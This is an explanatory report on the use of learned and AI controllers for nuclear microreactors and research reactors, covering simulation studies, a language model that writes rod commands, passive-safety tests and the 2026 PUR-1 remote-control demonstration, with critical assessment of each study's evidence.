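### Training a network to start up a microreactor

*Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (El-Genk and Schriener, 2026) describes each step of this training. The reactor, VSLLIM, is a University of New Mexico design that would produce up to 10 MW of heat. Natural circulation of liquid sodium cools its core. The paper calls its simulator a digital twin, although there is no real VSLLIM to supply it with data.

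One simulated start-up, or episode, runs as follows:

1. **State.** A network called the actor receives three numbers: the reactor's thermal power, the temperature of the sodium leaving the core and the sodium flow rate.
2. **Action.** The actor produces a mean and a standard deviation for the rod position. The program draws a position at random from that normal distribution, so training also covers moves close to the actor's current preference.
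3. **Response.** The rods move towards that position at no more than 0.125 mm per second, and the simulator calculates what the reactor does next.
4. **Reward.** The program scores how closely the reactor follows a target start-up. It ends the episode early if power, temperature or flow stays outside a set range for 60 seconds, so a bad attempt collects little reward.
5. **Update.** A second network, the critic, uses stored episodes to estimate the total future reward of each action. The program then adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates.

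The program multiplies future rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a reward 100 steps ahead has about 37 per cent of its full weight. In one training run, the actor first completed the start-up in episode 54.

The target start-up came from a conventional controller, a PID type without the integral term. It sets the speed of the rods according to the gap between actual and desired power, and it stops withdrawing them if total reactivity exceeds a limit:

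ρ < (1/α) × [|dρ/dt|/λ + |dρ/dt| × τ × ln(P_target/P)]

Here τ is the reactor period and λ is the decay rate of the delayed-neutron precursors. The product τ × ln(P_target/P) is how long power would take to reach the target at its present rate of growth. At 5 MW, with a target of 10 MW and a period of 1,000 seconds, that is 693 seconds. Rods that change reactivity by a millionth per second could remove about 0.0007 in that time. El-Genk and Schriener set α to 25, so the controller allows a twenty-fifth as much reactivity, or about 0.00003. The rule keeps power rising slowly enough for temperature feedback to catch up.

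They made 25 training runs, five of them for troubleshooting. Six runs produced 13 neural networks that could complete the start-up, and no network with 32 or fewer neurons per layer succeeded. They then installed trained networks in a software version of an industrial controller and connected it over a local computer network to the simulator, which ran in real time. Three of the neural networks levelled off at 9.8, 9.93 and 10.02 MW against a target of 10. One trained only on the 10 MW start-up finished 2.8 per cent above a 7.5 MW target, about 2.5 per cent above a 5 MW target and within 0.1 per cent of a 2 MW target.

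These results show that a network can reproduce a gradual start-up without the explicit limit on reactivity. They cannot show that it improves on conventional control, because it learned by copying a conventional controller. That controller keeps adjusting the rods until power reaches the target, whereas some of the networks settled a few per cent away. An engineer can also check the conventional controller's reactivity limit by reading a formula, while whatever replaced that limit in the network is spread over thousands of numerical weights.

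The team's previous network used supervised learning, which means it learned from recorded examples of correct rod positions and never acted on the simulator during training. It predicted the positions in test data very accurately, but when it controlled the simulated reactor, one version levelled off at 6.37 MW instead of 10 MW, and others raised power too fast. A slightly wrong rod position changes the power, so the next readings differ from anything in the training data, and the network had never learned to recover. High accuracy on recorded plant data is therefore weak evidence that a controller will work.

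Much of the start-up was outside the network's control. Fixed routines withdrew the emergency shutdown rods and then brought the reactor to criticality, each on a person's command. Another fixed routine raised power to 100 kilowatts before the network took over. In October 2025, two Purdue University graduate students in Indiana ran the whole sequence remotely on the simulator in New Mexico.

### Following a changing load

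VSLLIM's network was modelled on a conventional controller, while other studies compare a learned controller with a conventional one. In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025) simulated a microreactor that adjusts its power with control drums. The learned controller tracked the target better than a conventional PID controller on short power changes, and coped better with random noise added to the power readings. Over 300-minute runs, long enough for xenon to build up, PID was more accurate, though the learned controller stayed within 1 per cent of the target. This may be because the integral term of a PID controller is good at removing slow drift.

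A microreactor has several control drums, and turning them unevenly heats one side of the core more than the other. The University of Michigan's *reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) describes eight cooperating learned controllers, one for each drum of the simulated Holos-Quad design, and reports that they trained more efficiently than earlier approaches. Learning is more promising for coordinating many drums than for following a single power target, because a basic PID loop has only one error and one output.

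An earlier study dealt with the same problem in a reactor running at constant power. *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a simulated heat-pipe reactor inspired by Westinghouse's eVinci. The learned controller chose drum positions that kept reactivity within 0.0001 of critical and divided power almost equally among the core's sections. Training took about an hour and each decision about 0.025 seconds. The controller was trained on a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the detailed physics model.

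Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear laboratory, is developing a predictive controller called ACORN for microreactors. In September 2025, Agarwal reported tests comparing ACORN with PID control on a model of PUR-1, Purdue's small research reactor. One version of ACORN predicted power with a neural network. The other used SINDy, a method that finds a short set of equations to fit recorded data. The table gives the mean squared tracking error, with the number of control actions in brackets.

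| Seconds between actions | PID | Predictive, SINDy | Predictive, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000033 (177) | 0.000108 (18) | 0.000612 (565) |
| 5 | 0.000052 (110) | 0.000120 (36) | 2.090680 (54) |
| 10 | 0.000480 (45) | 0.000144 (30) | 0.001281 (244) |
| 20 | 0.000976 (24) | 0.000637 (17) | 0.000948 (132) |

PID tracked best when it could act every second or every five seconds, and the SINDy version tracked best at longer intervals. This is expected, because PID reacts to errors and so needs to act often, while predicting ahead helps more when the next action is 20 seconds away.

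The differences in error at short intervals are small. Agarwal gives no units, but if the errors are fractions of full power, PID's typical error at one second was about 0.6 per cent and the SINDy version's was about 1 per cent. The SINDy version took a tenth as many actions, so a licensee who cares about wear on the rod drives might prefer it even where PID is more accurate.

The neural-network version was never the best, and its error of 2.09 at the five-second setting is more than a thousand times larger than any other figure in the table. Agarwal does not explain this error and describes the neural networks' performance as comparable. The figure may be a misprint, but the number of actions in that run, 54, is also out of line with the 565, 244 and 132 at the other settings, which suggests that the controller itself failed. If so, the failure matters more than the averages, because a controller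 that works at one, ten and twenty seconds but fails at five is hard to trust at other settings.

### Supervising a plant over months

Operators also decide how hard to run the plant and when to stop it for maintenance. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025) gave these decisions to a supervisory program trained by machine learning. Their reactor, one of a group of advanced designs the industry calls Generation IV, uses molten fluoride salt as its coolant and produces 280 MW of heat.

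Once a month, the learned supervisor sets hourly power targets for the month ahead, balancing the requested grid power schedule against wear on two pumps. It also decides whether to shut down for pump maintenance. A separate program called a reference governor tests each target on a surrogate model of the plant and changes the target if the model predicts that a pump's flow will fall too low or that a salt temperature will exceed 890 kelvin. Three ordinary PID loops then move the rods and run the pumps.

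In 2022 Dave and colleagues designed a control hierarchy for a 320 MW salt-cooled reactor in which an upper layer enforced limits on requested power changes and a lower layer moved the equipment. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) instead trained the controller with penalties for breaking the limits, and compared penalties that adjusted during training with fixed ones. When the trained controller was moved to the full plant model, its actions were still clipped to keep the plant stable.

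Lim and colleagues simulated a year of operation that began with worn pumps. The supervisor shut the plant down after one month to service both pumps, and the governor held power below the supervisor's targets in two later months. They examined the first 24 hours in detail and found that the surrogate's estimate of power stayed within 1 per cent of the fuller simulation. After a simulated sudden disturbance from the steam generator, the surrogate recalibrated itself to the new conditions.

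The most useful result comes from a load-following test in which the governor failed to keep the salt temperature within its limit. The governor predicted that the requested power would push the temperature too high, and it reduced the target. But the surrogate slightly underestimated the temperature response, so the temperature still exceeded the limit in the fuller simulation. The surrogate's errors were largest while power was changing, when a governor is most likely to be needed. A wider margin below the 890-kelvin limit would help but reduce output somewhat.

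The supervisor trained on a compressed version of the surrogate, and this version can simulate 60 months of operation in about one second of computing. The surrogate itself approximates a physics code from Argonne National Laboratory, which models a plant that nobody has built. Lim and colleagues measured the error between the surrogate and the physics code, and it was large enough to make the governor fail. Nobody can measure the error between the physics code and a real plant of this design until one is built.

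### Language models as reactor controllers

*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to write control-rod commands. The model has 360 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and training took six hours on one consumer graphics card. It receives the starting and target power as text and writes a position, start time and speed for each of two banks of control rods. A simulator of a pressurised-water reactor carries out the command and returns the final power.

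In the first stage of training, the model trained on rod commands without power values and learned what a valid command looks like. In the second, it learned which commands produce which changes in power. A version that skipped the first stage reached the target in only 0.3 per cent of runs.

Lee and colleagues trained the model on three quantities of simulated examples and tested each version in 2,000 runs.

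| Training examples | Runs within 1% of target power | Runs within 5% | Runs off by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 0 |

As the number of examples grew, failures became fewer and came from different manoeuvres. With 1,000 examples, 576 of the 771 large errors came from moving the second bank alone, the simplest manoeuvre. With 10,000 examples, only 4 of the 89 large errors came from that manoeuvre, while 68 came from moving both banks at once. With 100,000 examples, there were no large errors, but 53 runs still missed the target by more than 5 per cent. In 52 of those runs, both banks moved at once, a manoeuvre that succeeded in only 23 of 75 attempts.

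The model's remaining two-bank movements seem to be a flaw that more training reduced but did not remove. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model keeps these movements for the rare cases that need them, but their own results are evidence against this. Every power change larger than 10 per cent succeeded, so all 52 failures must have occurred on changes of 10 per cent or less, which need the least rod movement.

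Zero large errors in 2,000 runs is also limited evidence. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670, with 95 per cent confidence. Bye's figure for reactor control is a failure rate of around one in a million. Demonstrating that rate by the same method would take about three million runs without a failure.

The zero result also depended on starting every run with the rods in the same place. Lee and colleagues trained another version on 100,000 examples split between two starting positions. About two runs in 2,000 from the original position ended more than 10 per cent off target, compared with about 36 in 2,000 from the new one, where the worst run was off by 21.2 per cent. A real reactor starts each manoeuvre from a different combination of rod positions, fuel age and xenon, so training a controller for one would probably take far more than 100,000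 examples.

For comparison, a "single-gain PID" controller came within 5 per cent of the target in 40.7 per cent of runs, and a "gain-scheduled PID" in 75.8 per cent. Lee and colleagues explain that neither is a PID controller in the usual sense. The simulator accepts one command at the start and reports only the final power, so no controller can use feedback to correct itself during a run, and feedback is the main reason PID works. The baselines just multiply the desired power change by a fixed number to get a rod movement.

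Even so, the gain-scheduled rule succeeded every time in four of the six categories of power change. It did worst on large reductions, succeeding only 16.9 per cent of the time, because it relied mainly on a bank of rods that was already deep in the core and had little effect left. The language model could use the other bank. A rule that switched banks at that point might close much of the gap. Lee and colleagues say they have not shown an advantage over modern conventional control, and they plan a comparison with predictive controllers. They present the model as a possible component of a larger system that would check the actions it proposes.

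Other researchers have given language models a smaller role. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connects OpenAI's GPT-4o to an experimental rig that uses heaters in place of nuclear fuel. An operator types a question, and the model picks a calculation and explains the answer. Some of the calculations are as simple as multiplying voltage by current to get power. The model helps with monitoring but does not control the rig.

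Both experiments used models far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their results don't show the most a current AI agent could do with a plant simulator. A good test would run such an agent on a full-scope training simulator, the kind used to qualify operators, and compare its results with those of licensed crews facing the same unfamiliar faults.

### Start-up, emergencies and competing goals

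Start-up involves more equipment than load following. Lim and colleagues describe a controller that Bae and colleagues trained to manage the reactor coolant during a simulated start-up by switching on coolant pumps and taking steam generators out of use. El-Genk and Schriener adapted their training program from one by Bae and two co-authors. In South Korea, Bang and Kim use reinforcement learning to plan how a nuclear plant should vary its output over a day as renewable generation rises and falls (*Generating Daily Load-Following Operation Scenarios by using Pre-trained Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

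Load following in a real reactor also has several goals at once. Park, of the Korean company GNP System, lists four for small modular reactors: tracking the power target, suppressing swings in xenon, keeping a margin against overheating at the fuel's surface, and running efficiently. Lee and colleagues scored only the first, but a controller can track its power target exactly while using up the overheating margin that an operator would have protected.

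Emergencies are harder to simulate than the cases above, because the controller has to work out what has happened before it can choose an action. In the VSLLIM and language-model tests, every instrument was accurate and every pump and rod worked as expected. Good results in those tests support claims about automatic control of a plant without faults, but they are not evidence that a machine can diagnose faults when they occur.

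### From the simulator to the plant

Some of these gaps are easy to close. Researchers can add stuck rods, failed pumps and false readings to a simulator and train on them. Tunkle and colleagues added random noise, but this tests only a mild problem, since noisy readings scatter around the true value and tend to average out. A failed sensor may report 75 per cent power while actual power climbs to 90 per cent. A PID controller with a target of 80 per cent would then keep withdrawing the rods until the protection system intervened. A learned controller that also reads temperature and flow has enough information to detect the contradiction, but it will use that information properly only if its training rewarded it for doing so.

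Simulators cannot test a controller against faults that nobody has imagined, a limit that also applies to operator training. Unnoticed errors in a simulator's physics are also hard to detect. El-Genk and Schriener trained and tested their networks on the same model of VSLLIM, so if that model overstates the effect of a control rod, the results will still look good because the training and the test share the error. Testing on a second simulator written by another team would expose some of these errors. Lee and colleagues did use a second simulator, and over 94 per cent of runs ended within 1 per cent of the target, but they retrained the model for it first. Their test therefore shows how well the training method transfers, but not whether a finished controller would still work if the physics changed.

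Researchers could fix weak baselines without new technology. Lee and colleagues set the gains of their two conventional rules using 6 and 40 simulated runs, but trained the language model on 100,000. A fairer comparison would give specialists in conventional control the same simulator and the same time to tune their own controller, then test both controllers on cases that neither side had seen.

A simulator also leaves out whatever its builders considered unimportant, such as a rod drive that sticks slightly or a detector that drifts as it ages. Small research reactors have real drives and detectors, and they produce very little decay heat, so mistakes there have minor consequences. INL planned to follow the 2025 comparison by testing ACORN on PUR-1's own digital control system.

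## Tests and operating experience on real reactors

Several reactors have shut themselves down or followed a changing load without human action, nearly all of them without AI. Tests of AI on real reactors are newer and more modest. The most prominent US test of 2026 used a university reactor that produces less heat than a household boiler.

### Losing cooling at full power

Experimental Breeder Reactor-II (EBR-II) in Idaho produced 62.5 MW of heat and about 20 MW of electricity, which puts it at the upper end of the microreactor range. Liquid sodium cooled its metal fuel, and the core, pumps and heat exchanger sat in one large pool of sodium. On 3 April 1986, the operators deliberately took away the reactor's cooling twice while an international audience of specialists watched.

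For the first test, the operators disabled the scram that a loss of flow would normally trigger, then switched off the main coolant pumps with the reactor at full power. The sodium passing through the core slowed and grew hotter. The metal of the core expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died down. Core temperatures peaked after about 90 seconds, then fell much lower, while natural circulation carried off the decay heat. In the second test, the operators stopped the rest of the plant from removing heat from the sodium. The pool warmed, warmer sodium entered the core, and expansion again shut the reactor down.

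Planchon, Golden and colleagues, in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, report that neither shutdown needed a scram, an operator or any special device in the core. Temperatures changed mildly, as calculations had predicted, and the tests did not damage the core or the plant.

The staff had first run loss-of-flow tests from reduced power, in May 1985, to stay well below the temperature at which the fuel and its metal cladding begin to melt into each other. According to *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II*, selected measurements agreed well with the predictions. The staff then moved to full power.

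Resolving the dispute over passive safety requires full-scale evidence like this, which came from a plant that had already run for about two decades. It supports the claim that physics can make operator action unnecessary, at least for a loss of cooling in a reactor of this design. A reactor with different fuel or coolant would need its own tests.

Idaho National Laboratory's comparison of the EBR-II tests with the meltdowns at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl fits only Three Mile Island, which lost cooling. Chernobyl began with a surge of power, which neither test tried to reproduce. Decay heat also still has to be removed eventually. An hour after a long run at full power, EBR-II would still have produced about 0.6 MW, and its large pool of sodium only gave people more time to deal with that heat.

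### A reactor that works like a thermostat

In March 2018, NASA and the US Department of Energy tested a much smaller reactor in Nevada, called KRUSTY (Kilowatt Reactor Using Stirling Technology). It was a prototype power source for spacecraft and bases on other worlds. It ran continuously for 28 hours, produced between 1.5 and 5 kilowatts of heat, and reached a fuel temperature of 880°C. Its Stirling engines, which turn heat into motion and then electricity, were rated at 80 watts each and delivered about 90. The project cost less than $20 million.

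NASA (2018) set three objectives for the KRUSTY test: hold 4 kilowatts at 800°C, check that the reactor stayed stable and followed its load in both normal and abnormal conditions, and collect data for checking computer models. Load following was the important one for judging whether a reactor needs operators. Temperature feedback alone matched KRUSTY's power to what the engines drew, and some microreactor developers intend their designs to work the same way. The position of the control rod sets the temperature the core returns to, much as a dial sets a household thermostat.

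KRUSTY therefore did the job that most simulation studies set for a learned controller, with no controller making the adjustments. Its operating conditions were easier than a power plant's. Xenon hardly matters at a few kilowatts, and one hour after the run ended, the core's heat output was no more than about 30 watts by the decay-heat formula. The test was also too short to provide evidence about wear. Even so, an engineer who proposes a learned controller for a very small reactor should first show that the reactor needs one.

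### Unattended operation under licence

Canada's SLOWPOKE-2 research reactors have the longest record of unattended running. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories developed the design and supplied eight SLOWPOKE reactors. It calls the SLOWPOKE the only reactor in the world considered safe enough to license for unattended operation. The core is a cylinder about 22 cm wide and high. At the Royal Military College, it sits in a pool about 5 metres below ground level, in what World Nuclear News' *CNL to refuel Slowpoke reactor* describes as an ordinary classroom-size room with a tall ceiling. The reactor produces 20 kilowatts of heat, but the college uses only its neutrons.

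A regulator can accept a control room with no operator in it because the reactor runs at low power and its core holds only about 0.004 of reactivity beyond what it needs to stay critical. Even if all of that excess entered at once, the reactor would not become critical on prompt neutrons alone. The formula for a sudden step in reactivity gives a period of about 8 seconds, and the warming water would soon stop the rise in power. So a faulty controller can pull the control rod all the way out and do little harm.

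According to the Royal Military College of Canada's *Canada & SLOWPOKE*, a naval lieutenant designed and installed the reactor's present digital control system in 2001 as part of a master's degree, using LabVIEW, a software package common in laboratories. Nobody would run a large plant that way, but it is reasonable here because public safety does not depend on the software.

In June 2023, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission gave the Royal Military College of Canada a 20-year licence renewal for its SLOWPOKE-2 reactor and École Polytechnique de Montréal a 10-year renewal for its own SLOWPOKE-2, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The college had originally asked for only 10 years, according to the commission's *Royal Military College of Canada SLOWPOKE-2 research reactor*. Its reactor had been in operation since 1985, so the commission had almost four decades of experience to judge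 by. Microreactor developers will not have a comparable record for a long time.

### Digital control at MIT in the 1980s

The reactors above needed little control because their behaviour was naturally limited. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried the harder task of having a computer change the power of a reactor without such limits, using the university's own 5 MW research reactor.

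*Considerations in the Design and Implementation of Control Laws* (Bernard and Lanning, 1992) begins with the skilled operator, who plans an action, predicts the plant's response, carries out the action and then assesses whether the plant behaved as expected. The analogue controllers of the time could only carry out actions. Digital controllers could in principle do all four, and prediction turned out to matter most.

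Levelling off at a target power is difficult because the operator has to start before power reaches it. In the earlier example, a reactor with 0.001 of excess reactivity doubles its power every 48 seconds. If its rods can remove 0.00002 per second, bringing reactivity back to zero takes 50 seconds. By a simplified calculation, power rises by about another fifth in that time, so an operator who waits for the target before moving the rods will overshoot it. Experienced operators judge well when to start, and a computer needs some equivalent of that judgement.

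One experimental controller was programmed to withdraw a control rod at constant speed until power reached the target, without letting the reactor period fall below a set minimum. It worked well under normal conditions. On 12 March 1984, the researchers allowed a shorter period than the one they had tuned it for, and power overshot the target. The controller had added the extra reactivity but could not remove it fast enough, because delayed neutrons from the earlier rise were still increasing faster than it could cut the prompt neutrons.

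In the other experiment, on 4 April 1983, the period was normal but the control rod started where it had little effect, so the controller kept withdrawing it until it reached the end of its travel. A rod has most effect when its tip is near the middle of the core and little when it is almost fully out, so pushing it back in did almost nothing at first, and power overshot again. Bernard and Lanning note that something similar happened at Chernobyl. Their tests never exceeded the reactor's limits for power or period, only stricter ones that they had set for the experiments.

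To fix this, they built a model of the reactor into the controller. The controller uses the model to calculate how fast the rod should move to keep power on a chosen path, then corrects the result with measurements. They chose to command rod speed instead of rod position because a change in speed affects the prompt neutrons immediately, whereas the delayed neutrons depend on earlier power levels and cannot be changed on demand. In trials on the MIT reactor and on a second reactor at Sandia National Laboratories, power followed the target path very closely. The reactivity limit in El-Genk and Schriener's conventional start-up controller is based on the same logic, since it prevents the controller from adding more reactivity than the rods can remove in the time available.

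The two overshoots show the value of testing learned controllers from different starting conditions. The simple controller appeared to work until researchers changed those conditions, as did Lee and colleagues' language model on its simulator. Bernard and Lanning found the simple controller's weakness by deliberately testing for it on a real reactor, with limits tight enough to make failure harmless.

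### The PUR-1 demonstration

PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor in Indiana, dates from 1962 and sits in a pool of water. *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets ‘Unprecedented’ NRC License*, a report in the trade magazine POWER, lists its thermal power as 12 kilowatts and its usual running level as 1 kilowatt. In 2019 it became the first US reactor with an NRC licence for fully digital instruments and controls, which makes it convenient for testing software.

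In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced that a team from the laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois had adjusted PUR-1's power remotely and automatically in real time. The work linked three sites: the reactor in Indiana, high-performance computers in Idaho, and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. Put together with the description of the equipment in Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, the loop worked roughly as follows:

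1. Sensors at PUR-1 measured the reactor's state, and a one-way link carried the readings out to the digital twin.
2. Computers in Idaho used the readings and the twin to calculate a small correction to power.
3. A data platform called DeepLynx delivered the command to a motor at the reactor pool.
4. The motor moved an auxiliary rod, which slightly changed the reactivity.
5. The reactor's own neutron detectors registered the change, and the cycle began again.

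Purdue could do this safely because commands from Idaho could move only the auxiliary rod, which is separate from PUR-1's three control rods. Theos and colleagues describe it as a sealed plastic container of indium foils on an aluminium arm, which displaces some of the water in the pool and slightly changes the number of neutrons. It belongs to a separate test rig with its own controller. The reactor's control system can send data out through a device called a data diode, but nothing can come back in through it. A bad command from Idaho could therefore do no more than move the auxiliary rod to the wrong place. PUR-1's protection system stayed in charge throughout.

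The team automated the reactor's control in two steps. First it used an ordinary automatic adjustment system, which the laboratory calls a digital control loop. Then it made the loop "further autonomous" with a reinforcement-learning model that ran in software simulating the reactor's physics. The laboratory reports that the team reduced small fluctuations in power and held the reactor steady, and that nobody on site moved a control rod by hand during the adjustments.

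That account omits the running times, the number of people present and how closely power stayed on target. The American Nuclear Society's magazine, Nuclear News, covered the demonstration two days later in *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) but added none of these details. US rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever such a reactor runs, so someone was almost certainly at the console in Indiana. The announcement also does not separate the results of the two steps, so it lacks the comparison that would have been most useful, how well the learned controller held power compared with the ordinary loop.

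### What was new

Automatic control of a research reactor's power was decades old by 2026. Setting the PUR-1 demonstration beside the earlier work makes the differences clearer.

| | MIT, 1980s | Royal Military College, since 2001 | PUR-1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine adjusts power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine moves the reactor's own control rods | Yes | Yes | No, only an auxiliary rod |
| Learned controller | No | No | In the second step |
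| Controller far from the reactor | No | No | Yes, about 2,000 km away |
| Operator at the controls | Required | Not required in automatic mode | Required |

The Purdue test's new features were remote control and machine learning. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, describes the test as a first only for the United States.

Distance adds little delay to remote control as long as the connection works. A signal crosses 2,000 km of optical fibre in about a hundredth of a second. In separate tests at PUR-1, Theos and colleagues measured an average of 0.39 seconds to encrypt, send and decrypt up to 2,000 reactor signals, and they aim to finish each full cycle of measurement and calculation within one second. A step increase of 0.001 in reactivity makes power grow by about 1.5 per cent per second after the initial jump, so a loop with a one-second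 cycle has plenty of time to correct it.

The learning part is harder to assess. Holding power steady against small drifts is automatic control, whether engineers tune the controller or it learns from a simulator. PUR-1 already has a regulating rod that operators move to correct these drifts. The laboratory's account doesn't describe the machine diagnosing a fault or choosing between courses of action. Chris Ritter, the division's director at Idaho National Laboratory, said the reactor's own safety controls "always have the final say in this experiment".

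The demonstration provided limited evidence of the controller's intelligence, but it showed that a controller trained on a model could operate in a working loop of sensors, networks and motors. Simulators tend to leave out these parts, and they did cause trouble. Theos and colleagues found that the ultrasonic sensor measuring the auxiliary rod's position picked up echoes from nearby objects and occasionally reported a false position. They had to move the sensor and smooth its readings.

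### How accurate is the digital twin?

A controller that plans ahead needs a good model, and PUR-1 has one of the few digital twins that researchers have checked against a running reactor. Theos and colleagues compared the twin's predictions with measurements over two cycles in which power rose from zero to 10 per cent, then to 65 per cent, and returned to zero. Operators moved the control rods during these runs, while the twin only monitored the reactor and made forecasts.

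The twin's power predictions differed from the measured power by 9.2 per cent on average, narrowly meeting Theos and colleagues' target of better than 90 per cent accuracy. They attribute most of the error to slightly wrong figures for how much reactivity each rod controls and small errors that add up as one model feeds the next.

The detailed neutron simulation was also slow, originally taking about two hours per run, so the team ran it 2,500 times in advance and trained faster surrogate models on the results. The surrogate for the distribution of neutrons in the core had an average error of 3.6 per cent against the detailed simulation and 17.8 per cent against measurements from gold foils that the team had irradiated beside the core. Many simulation studies report only a surrogate's error against the simulation, which does not show how well it matches the reactor.

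An error of 9 per cent matters more in a system that decides in advance whether an action is safe than in a loop that holds power steady. The first relies only on its forecast, while the loop can correct itself from the measured power every second, so it works even with a mediocre model.

### Choosing an action step by step

Purdue has also built a system meant to choose among actions and judge their consequences, which is closer to an operator's job. Stylianos Chatzidakis leads the team, which includes the supervisor of the PUR-1 reactor. Both are licensed senior operators of PUR-1. Chatzidakis (2026) called the system "semi-autonomous" at a March 2026 review of the US microreactor research programme. The system works in five steps.

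1. **Diagnose the state.** A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, classifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up, shutting down or holding constant power. Neural networks also estimate what the radiation and power readings ought to be. A large gap between the estimate and the reading suggests a fault or tampering, and another program identifies the signal responsible.
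2. **Restrict the permitted actions.** Fixed rules written by people cut down the list of things the system may do.
3. **Forecast the effects.** A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, predicts how the reactor will respond to each remaining action.
4. **Score the forecasts.** The system uses fuzzy logic, which grades statements by degree instead of treating them as true or false. A forecast might be "close to the target" to a degree of 0.9.
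5. **Exclude unsafe actions.** The system rules out any action whose forecast exceeds a safety constraint, however well it would otherwise score, and picks the best of the rest.

In an example with invented numbers, PUR-1 is holding 60 per cent power, an operator asks for 65, and the limit for the test is 70.

| Candidate action | Do the rules allow it? | Highest power forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
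| Leave the rod where it is | Yes | 60% | Scores 0.2 |
| Withdraw it 1 cm | Yes | 64.5% | Scores 0.9, chosen |
| Withdraw it 2 cm | Yes | 71% | Excluded as unsafe |
| Withdraw it 10 cm | No | None made | Never considered |

The design is easier to inspect than a network that turns readings directly into rod movements. An engineer can examine every stage and see which actions the system evaluated, what outcome it predicted for each and why it rejected some of them. When it makes a bad choice, the record should show whether the diagnosis, the forecast or the scoring was wrong.

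The second and fifth steps both keep the system from doing something dangerous, but the second is more dependable. Its rule against a 10 cm withdrawal holds no matter what the neural networks do, whereas the fifth step's exclusion of the 2 cm withdrawal depends entirely on the forecast. If the transformer's forecast for the 1 cm withdrawal were too low by as much as the digital twin's average error, the true peak would be 70.4 per cent instead of 64.5, and the system would have chosen an action that breaks the limit. Lim and colleagues' reference governor failed in this way on a simulator. The usual solution is to set the fixed rules tightly enough that no permitted action can do harm, even if the forecast is wrong. This is easy on a reactor as small as PUR-1 and gets harder as power rises.

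Chatzidakis points out that a shortage of data from abnormal states can limit how well diagnostic systems perform. Well-run reactors seldom have faults, so real examples are scarce, although staff at a research reactor can create harmless ones. The team has also tried detecting attacks on PUR-1's data. Theos and colleagues say that models trained on past data become unreliable when the reactor moves outside the conditions covered by that data, and recommend checking the models regularly against new measurements.

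How much authority the system has depends on how people connect it. The digital twin's display shows recommended actions that an operator can choose to apply to the test rig, which is operation by consent on the NRC's scale. In the July demonstration, the loop made its adjustments by itself. Because the equipment is much the same, Purdue could compare the two arrangements by having operators approve each action in one set of runs and only watch in the other.

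### What AI does at working plants

At commercial nuclear plants, the AI that gets the most attention helps workers search enormous collections of documents, including procedures, drawings, maintenance records and licensing papers. Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns the Diablo Canyon plant in California, has been adopting a search tool called Neutron Enterprise. According to Communications of the ACM, the tool is meant to cut searches from hours to seconds.

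Such tools became far more widely available in August 2026. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that Atomic Canyon and several industry groups were offering a "Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant" to every US plant that belongs to the groups. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, presents it as a way to help workers do more, never to replace them.

Purdue built a similar assistant for PUR-1. An operator types a question, and a language model searches the reactor's logs, technical limits, procedures and live data. It shows the answer alongside its reasoning steps and the passages it found, so the operator can check the answer against the original text. None of these tools moves a rod or opens a valve, so a wrong answer can affect the reactor only if a person believes it. That is still a risk, particularly when the person is in a hurry.

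These products give developers experience in making AI meet a plant's security and quality rules. They are not evidence that AI can operate a reactor, and their makers do not claim that they are.

### Prometheus and the human in the loop

The largest US programme for AI in reactor operation is Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory leads. Its stated aims have varied. In January 2026, the laboratory's director, John Wagner, described to Congress a reactor "designed, analyzed, manufactured, and operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention". POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* quotes this description and his promise to build reactors up to five times faster.

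By July, Prometheus was being described in milder terms. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* describes a partnership of 32 organisations, including Westinghouse, Oklo and the chip company Nvidia, that will use AI to design, license, manufacture, construct and operate reactors "with human-in-the-loop workflows". The project now aims to halve deployment times and operating costs. The Department of Energy selected it for $60 million over three years, the largest of 278 awards in its Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI. The department still had to negotiate the terms before paying anything. Industry has pledged more than $200 million towards the cost.

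There is little evidence that the phrase "human-in-the-loop" signals a retreat from running reactors without people. The department was already using it in February, in the research challenge that Prometheus answers, so the wording may simply follow the funder's. The phrase is also vague. A workflow that runs from design to operation has a human in the loop if an engineer signs off the drawings, even if nobody is at the controls later. The useful question for Prometheus is which actions at a running reactor will need a person's approval and which will go ahead unless someone objects.

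Some officials have been more direct about the long-term goal. In December 2025, a Department of Energy scientist gave a talk at the International Atomic Energy Agency. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* covered the talk, and the headline was that the administration's top nuclear scientists think AI can replace humans in power plants.

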